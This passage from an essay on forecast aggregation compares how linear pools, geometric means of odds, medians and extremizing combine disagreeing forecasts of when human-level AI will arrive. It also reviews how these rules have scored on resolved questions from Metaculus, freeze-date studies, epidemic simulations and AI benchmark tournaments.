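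A standard deviation of 2.2 also means that a typical forecaster is wrong about the odds by a factor of nine. That is a lot of random error for people who have read the same papers, which suggests that they disagree for some other reason.

Shared evidence doesn't always favour averaging log-odds. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss the philosopher David Christensen's example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. They saw the same bill and are equally good at arithmetic, so Christensen thinks they should find the two answers equally likely. Neither has any reason to believe the answer is $44. If A and E have read the same papers and one of them has made a single large mistake, their disagreement is like the friends', and the linear pool suits it better. Random error more naturally describes the disagreement among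 B, C and D, whose medians might differ because of many small judgments.

### Careless and strategic answers

The median is safest when a minority of the answers have little to do with the evidence. Another commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying, while the median is 1 in 100 million, which is correct.

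Someone else replied with the same numbers but a different question, which was whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people judge by the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus, and says 1 in 10. Here the outlier is the only forecast worth using, but taking the median discards it. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can get both cases right.

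So the reason for discounting E has to come from outside the forecasts. Christensen argues that people should judge explanations for a disagreement independently of their own reasoning about the disputed question. By that standard, dates in an impossible order would be a sign of carelessness, but E's distance from the others is not. Some views are strange enough to be exceptions. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Jennifer Lackey's example of a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, which is a good reason to stop treating him as an equal on the matter. E's view is far less strange, since a wait of 70 years was the median answer for full automation of human occupations in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

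An advantage of the median is that nobody has to identify the careless answers in advance. This matters in a survey with thousands of anonymous respondents, but less on a panel of five, where someone can ask E about the answer.

Often nobody will know which explanation is right. The consistent response is to average the results under each explanation, weighted by its plausibility. With equal weights on the four rows of the opening table, S(2050) is 16.6% and S(2100) is 3.0%. Nearly nine tenths of that 3.0% comes from the one in four chance that a single forecaster is right. Averaging over the possible reasons for disagreement therefore keeps a good part of the linear pool's late tail.

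### A project that pays only if AI is late

To see how the rules differ in practice, suppose a project costs 1 and pays 5 if the milestone arrives after 2050, and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is 5 × S(2050) − 1, so it breaks even when S(2050) is 20%.

| | S(2050) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3% | −0.94 |
| B | 6.2% | −0.69 |
| C | 13.7% | −0.32 |
| D | 36.0% | +0.80 |
| E | 81.4% | +3.07 |
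| Linear pool | 27.7% | +0.38 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16.7% | −0.16 |
| Median pool | 13.7% | −0.32 |

A funder who trusts the linear pool would pay for the project, and one who trusts either of the other rules would not. Three of the five forecasters would also turn it down.

The linear pool is the only rule whose expected gain always equals the average of the five forecasters' own expected gains. Under any rule, the expected gain is 5 times the pooled probability, minus 1. The average of the forecasters' expected gains is 5 times their average probability, minus 1. These are equal only when the pooled probability is the forecasters' average probability.

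A funder should want the linear pool if one forecaster is right and nobody knows which, because the gain of 0.38 then correctly includes a one in five chance that E is right. The linear pool is also attractive as a fair compromise among people who share the money. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that decisions depend on probabilities, not log-odds, so a rule shouldn't let one person's confidence dominate the pooled probability. If A lowered S(2050) to one in a million, a funder using the geometric mean of odds would need a payoff of 34 instead of 6 to break even. With the linear pool, the required payoff would stay at about 3.6.

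Averaging the gains is a mistake when the forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two people each put S(2050) at 25%, so each expects the project to gain 0.25. *Average probabilities, not log odds* concedes that if both started from 50% and found independent evidence, the combined probability is 10%. The project then has an expected loss of 0.50, although both people favour it. If both started from 10%, the combined probability is 50% and the expected gain is 1.50.

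A group that averages its members' current probabilities before every decision can also accept bets that together are certain to lose money. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) describes a company board whose members disagree about two factories. A broker sells the board two bets a year apart, and each looks profitable by the board's average probability at the time. The bets cost $38,000 in total and pay back $37,000 whatever happens.

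The worked panel could fall into the same trap:

- Today the group buys a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the milestone arrives after 2050, with a refund if it arrives by the end of 2036. Given no arrival by then, the linear pool puts later arrival at 52%.
- It also pays 5 cents for a ticket that returns 10 cents if the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, which the pool considers 53% likely.
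- If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the members' updated forecasts average only 38%, so the group sells the first ticket for 40 cents.

The group loses 5 cents whether or not the milestone arrives by 2036. It can avoid the loss by keeping today's linear pool and updating that. The logarithmic pool also avoids the loss, but the geometric mean of odds does not.

### When the forecasters mean different things

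All of these explanations assume that A to E are forecasting the same event. They might instead agree completely about how AI will develop but use the word "AGI" differently. A might mean an AI that can do a research engineer's job, E one that can do every human occupation, and the others stages in between. Their published forecasts would look the same, but A and E could both be right if A's milestone arrived in 2031 and E's in 2097.

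The linear pool would treat the gaps between the panel's definitions as uncertainty about AI. Those gaps would account for 54% of the pool's variance on the logarithmic scale. The pool would give a 27.7% probability of arrival after 2050, which is the chance that a milestone picked at random from the five arrives that late. That number is useful to someone who reads "AGI" in a headline and can't tell what the writer meant, but not to the project's funder, whose contract has to name a milestone. Depending on the milestone, the panel's unanimous probability might be 1.3% or 81.4%, and neither a larger panel nor more research on AI would close that gap. Averaging the log-odds would give a narrower forecast, but still one for a milestone that nobody had defined.

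Most pooling theory assumes that everyone has assessed the same propositions. Elkin and Pettigrew review recent proposals for groups whose members have considered overlapping but different ones. For timelines, the simplest remedy is to ask everyone about one carefully defined milestone. If that isn't possible, each forecaster could estimate the delay between their own milestone and the one that matters.

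It isn't always clear whether two questions describe different events. In the 2023 survey, for example, there is an unexplained gap between the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations. If both questions describe the same achievement, the gap is an error in how people answer, and merging the answers is reasonable. If they describe different achievements, the merged S(2050) of 65% isn't a forecast of either.

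If E turned out to have a different milestone in mind, that would be a reason to leave E out of the worked panel. Leaving E out would lower the linear pool's S(2050) by 13 points, to 14.3%. Keeping E but switching from the linear pool to the geometric mean of odds would lower the pooled S(2050) by 11 points.

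## How the rules have scored on questions that resolved

The forecasts alone can't show why E disagrees with A, so it would help to know which rules have worked best in practice. Researchers have tested most of them on questions with known answers, from geopolitical events to the date of the first autumn freeze. Averaging log-odds has done well on yes-or-no questions, but results for whole distributions are mixed. Nearly all the questions tested resolved within a few years.

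### Two ways to keep score

Lower is better on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, so a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The same forecast scores 0.11 and 2.3 in those two cases, and a 0% forecast for something that happens gets an infinite score.

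The Brier and log scores can rank the pooling rules differently on a late tail. On the worked panel, the linear pool gives a 10.6% chance of arrival after 2100 and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.9%. If the true chance is 5%, the geometric mean of odds gets the better Brier score on average, because 0.9% is closer to 5% than 10.6% is. But the linear pool gets the better log score on average, because the log score heavily penalizes nearly ruling out something that happens. The linear pool has the better expected log score if the true chance is above about 4%, and the better expected Brier score if it is above about 6%.

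The Brier and log scores also differ when a question has more than two outcomes. The log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, while the Brier score also depends on how they divided the remaining probability. In a football example from *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster who gave the actual result 50% therefore gets a better Brier score than one who gave it 55%.

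Counting how often a pool lands on the right side of 50% is much less informative, because formulas that give different probabilities can still fall on the same side. Tammet and colleagues compare several formulas, including the linear pool, the geometric mean of odds, and multiplying the odds. If two sources report 30% and 80%, these three give 55%, 57% and 63%, which would all count as the same prediction.

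### Yes-or-no questions

The best-known test in favour of extremizing is in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* by Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), who pooled the forecasts of more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Their formula extremizes the average log-odds, with the power estimated from the data. It had the best Brier score of the methods they tried. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds beat both the linear pool and the median. Because every rule was scored on the same 69 outcomes, the test is smaller than the number of forecasters suggests.

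A larger comparison used 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, with a median of 78 forecasters per question. The analyst pooled the forecasts twice, once with more weight on recent forecasts and once with equal weights:

| | Brier, recency-weighted | Log, recency-weighted | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.409 |
| Median pool | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.417 |
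| Geometric mean of odds, extremized (power 2.5) | 0.115 | 0.386 | 0.430 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds beats the linear pool in every column, but not by much. Its log score of 0.370 is equivalent to giving the actual outcome 69.1% every time, and the linear pool's 0.392 is equivalent to giving it 67.6%. Using recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of rule. It improved the log score of the geometric mean of odds by 0.039, nearly twice the 0.022 gap between the two rules.

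Extremizing narrowly has the best Brier score but does clearly worse than the plain geometric mean of odds on the log score. One would expect this from a rule that is slightly better on most questions and badly overconfident on a few, and those few are the ones that matter for a late tail. The analyst also thought that the Metaculus community had been underconfident before 2020 and had since improved, which would leave less for extremizing to correct. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* explains that Metaculus's own algorithm weights forecasters by past performance and extremizes the result. That algorithm had the best log score, 0.359, though on only 722 of the questions, and the analyst noted that it had been doing worse more recently.

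A rule can also score better for reasons unrelated to how it handles disagreement. On Metaculus, the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities, without the usual rescaling, scored 0.368, slightly better than the geometric mean of odds. According to the analyst, this was because users tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", and leaving out the rescaling happens to lower the pooled probability.

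*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives another example, from repeated forecasts by an AI system. The paper's case for averaging log-odds is explicitly empirical, and part of the benefit comes from failed runs, which the system records as 50%. If nine runs forecast 2% and one fails, the linear pool gives 6.8% and the geometric mean of odds gives 2.9%. This is a sensible way to handle a crashed program, but it isn't evidence about how to treat E.

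Correcting individual forecasters before pooling them can help more than changing the pooling rule. *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014) adjusted each person's probabilities for miscalibration and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and gave better forecasts on 86% of the problems. The method needs past answers to learn the correction.

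None of these results is strong evidence about how the rules perform at extreme probabilities. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, 11 groups of four people answered 100 trivia questions, and the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds did about equally well. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the two rules seldom differ much. The Metaculus comparison covered a wider range, but its calculation limited probabilities to between 1% and 99%, so it tested the geometric mean of odds with that limit applied. On the worked panel, the 1% limit raises S(2100) from 0.9% to 3.2%, so even a convincing win on Metaculus would not support the 0.9% figure.

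### Growth, inflation and epidemics

The evidence on whole distributions conflicts. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares the two methods on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles did better whether the linear pool was too wide or too narrow.

Cooke reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 49 studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers. Cooke tested whether the true values fell between each pool's quantiles about as often as they should have. A perfectly calibrated pool would fail this test at the 5% level in two or three of the 49 studies by chance.

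| | Rejected at the 5% level | Rejected at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 28 | 15 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2 | 1 |
| Linear pool, weights based on performance | 3 | 1 |

The linear pool's record looks almost perfect, although a test on few questions can easily miss a pool that is somewhat too wide. The quantile average was also the most informative of the three, meaning the most concentrated. The results may conflict partly because an accuracy score rewards a narrow forecast that lands near the truth, while Cooke's test measures only calibration. The subjects also differ. Economists forecasting next year's inflation share most of their data and have decades of past values to go on. AI timelines seem closer to Cooke's panels, where experts had to judge unfamiliar quantities, so the 28 failures should carry more weight than the economists' reassuring results.

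Howerton and colleagues could control the reasons for disagreement because they simulated the outbreaks they were forecasting. They used four models to predict the spread of a disease through 1,000 people. The models had different transmission rates, and in one version of the experiment immunity faded in two of them and lasted in the other two. They then generated 1,000 outbreaks under each of ten possible truths and scored the pools with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

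When the models disagreed about immunity, the linear pool had the better score for total cases in 84% of the simulated outbreaks. The quantile average put much of its probability between the two plausible outcomes, where few outbreaks ended up. Immunity had little effect on the peak number of cases, where the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, so that their differences were noise, the quantile average had the better score 71% of the time.

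They also added a fifth model with a much higher transmission rate. Dropping the highest and lowest values at each point improved the linear pool's forecast of peak cases in 69% of outbreaks. The fifth model was wrong by design, because its rate was higher than the true rate in every simulation. The experiment shows that removing a mistaken outlier helps, so it supports trimming forecasters like E only if they are mistaken, which nobody yet knows.

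### The first hard freeze

The study of freeze dates by Cunen and colleagues is the test closest in form to an AI timeline. Each forecast is a survival curve for the date of an event, and some of the weather simulations end before the event happens, much as a survey might only ask about dates up to 2100.

Besides the linear pool, the beta-transformed pool and hazard blending, they tested a method of their own called Gaussian pooling. It converts each cumulative probability to a position z on a standard bell curve, averages the positions, and converts back:

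S_pool(t) = 1 − Φ((w₁·z₁(t) + w₂·z₂(t) − μ) / σ)

The number μ corrects a bias towards early or late dates, and σ corrects the width. A σ below 1 works like extremizing. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, only the weights remain to be estimated. This simple version is similar to the geometric mean of odds, since z and log-odds rise together in much the same way. With equal weights, it gives the worked panel an S(2050) of 19.3% and an S(2100) of 1.5%, compared with 16.7% and 0.9% for the geometric mean of odds.

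Cunen and colleagues first simulated freeze dates that depended on two hidden factors, with each forecasting source based on only one of them. Their 16 scenarios varied how many past years were available for fitting the pools, whether one source had much less information than the other, whether one was biased, and how many simulations each source provided. They then used real freezes at 103 sites in Norway and nearby parts of Scandinavia from 1999 to 2018. For these, they pooled a set of about 150 seasonal forecasts made on 1 September with a set of 11 shorter forecasts made on 30 September. For each site and year, they fitted the pools on the other 19 years.

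The scores below combine the Brier scores for whether the freeze had happened by each day. The three simulated columns are scenarios without bias.

| | Simulated, 1,000 past years | Simulated, 20 past years | Simulated, 20 past years, one weak source | Real freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better single source | 0.0778 | 0.0777 | 0.0776 | 0.0748 |
| Linear pool | 0.0702 | 0.0728 | 0.0780 | 0.0723 |
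| Hazard blending | 0.0707 | 0.0724 | 0.0785 | 0.0735 |
| Gaussian, weights only | 0.0688 | 0.0695 | 0.0776 | 0.0726 |
| Gaussian, with μ and σ | 0.0692 | 0.0717 | 0.0807 | 0.0762 |
| Beta-transformed, with α and β | 0.0697 | 0.0727 | 0.0808 | 0.0760 |

The weights-only Gaussian pool beat the linear pool in 14 of the 16 simulated scenarios and tied in another. That fits the theory, because each simulated source had separate evidence and, apart from any deliberate bias, drew the right conclusion from it. On real freezes the advantage disappeared, and the linear pool was ahead by 0.0003. The nearest available match to AI timelines therefore doesn't settle whether it is better to average probabilities or something like log-odds.

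The more flexible pools needed more data than they had. With 1,000 past years of data, their extra parameters corrected the linear pool's excess width and any bias in the sources, but with only 20 the pools became overconfident. On the real freezes, they did worse than the seasonal forecast alone. Someone forecasting AI timelines would have even less data, because there are no past arrivals.

Even the linear pool did well only because its weights were fitted to past data, separately for each site. It scored 0.0723 with those weights and 0.0747 with equal weights, which is almost the same as the seasonal forecast alone. Nearly all the benefit of pooling therefore came from learning how much weight to give each source at each site. Cunen and colleagues note that economists often find that equal weights beat fitted ones, and suggest that weather differs because its forecasts come from physical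 models.

Bias mattered more than the differences above, and a bias shared by the forecasts can reverse the ranking of the rules. The scores above come from forecasts that Cunen and colleagues had already corrected against past temperatures. On the uncorrected forecasts, the linear pool scored 0.0837 and the beta-transformed pool 0.0745, and only the beta-transformed pool beat a forecast based purely on past freeze dates.

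### Forecasts of AI progress

A few pooled forecasts about AI have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and domain experts made in mid-2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. Weak evidence suggests that the median also beat a forecast of no change, but it didn't beat extending the current trend.

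The Institute's summary compares the median with individuals, not with other pooling rules. But it gives each group's probability for four AI outcomes that happened, so treating each group as one forecaster allows a rough comparison of the rules. Three are scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025.

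| | Superforecasters | Experts | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Extremized (power 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 6.1% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% | 30.6% | 22.6% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Average log score | 2.60 | 1.55 | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.91 |

The extremized pool scores worse than either group. Both groups had underestimated AI, so making their shared opinion more confident increased the error. Four surprises in the same direction aren't enough to rank the rules in general, but they illustrate how badly extremizing can fail when forecasters share a mistake.

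This doesn't support a fat late tail, because AI progress came early and the forecasters had given too little probability to the early side. The linear pool also helps on the early side by keeping the views of people like A as well as those of people like E.

Forecasters were too optimistic about technology on the tournament's climate questions, though they had been too pessimistic on AI benchmarks. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Because forecasters can be far off in either direction, we can't infer from their record on AI benchmarks which error they will make about the last steps to human-level AI.

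Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people forecast a single year. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. On the others, it was 7 points too high for a set of software problems, 13 points too low for computer use and 20 points too low for cybersecurity. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, while the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

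The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in several areas. Three of these questions resolved, all as "yes", after median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65%. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Extremizing with a power of 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.271. With only three questions, one different outcome could have reversed that result.

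Survey respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to shift weight between the two groups. Hardly any respondents resembled E, though, since about 90% expected human-level AI by 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their opinions about long-run risks. Those opinions concern catastrophes, not arrival dates, but the finding gives another reason to doubt that timeline forecasters should be weighted by their short-run scores.

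### How far the results reach

Most of these questions resolved within about three years, and the freeze forecasts within a few months, while a forecast for 2050 has a horizon of 24 years. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of long-range geopolitical forecasting, aimed only to find out whether such forecasts do reasonably well on any topic. If even that was in doubt, a gap of 0.02 in log score on Metaculus is weak evidence for choosing between 27.7% and 16.7%.

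Short-range questions also tend to resolve in favour of the status quo. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of its simple algorithms partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions, pushing a low probability lower usually improves the score. An AI milestone is unlikely to arrive next year, so extremizing would typically raise the probability of a longer wait. But the worked panel already gives arrival after 2050 a low probability, and the same rule lowers it further. A good record on short-range questions therefore doesn't obviously justify near-certainty that the milestone will arrive by 2050.

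Testing the tail directly would take many questions. Suppose the linear pool gives each of a set of independent events a 10.6% chance, while the geometric mean of odds gives each 0.9%. If the linear pool is right, the chance that none of the events happens is about 11% for 20 events and doesn't fall below 5% until there are 27. AI milestones are far from independent, because a general slowdown would delay most of them together, so 27 milestones would provide much less evidence than 27 independent events.

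At any given time, the "when" questions that have resolved are disproportionately those whose events came early, which makes pools with fat late tails look worse than they are. For example, the Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, and it resolved in 2025 because AI won gold that year. If AI had fallen short, the question would still be open and would not appear among the forecasters' mistakes.

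Researchers can reduce this bias by scoring every forecast on whether the event has happened by each date that has passed, as Cunen and colleagues do with their daily Brier scores. That way, milestones that AI hasn't reached also count. In 2030, for example, the tournament will resolve a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will test the early part of their forecasts, but no scoring method can test S(2050) directly until the milestone arrives or 2050 ends.
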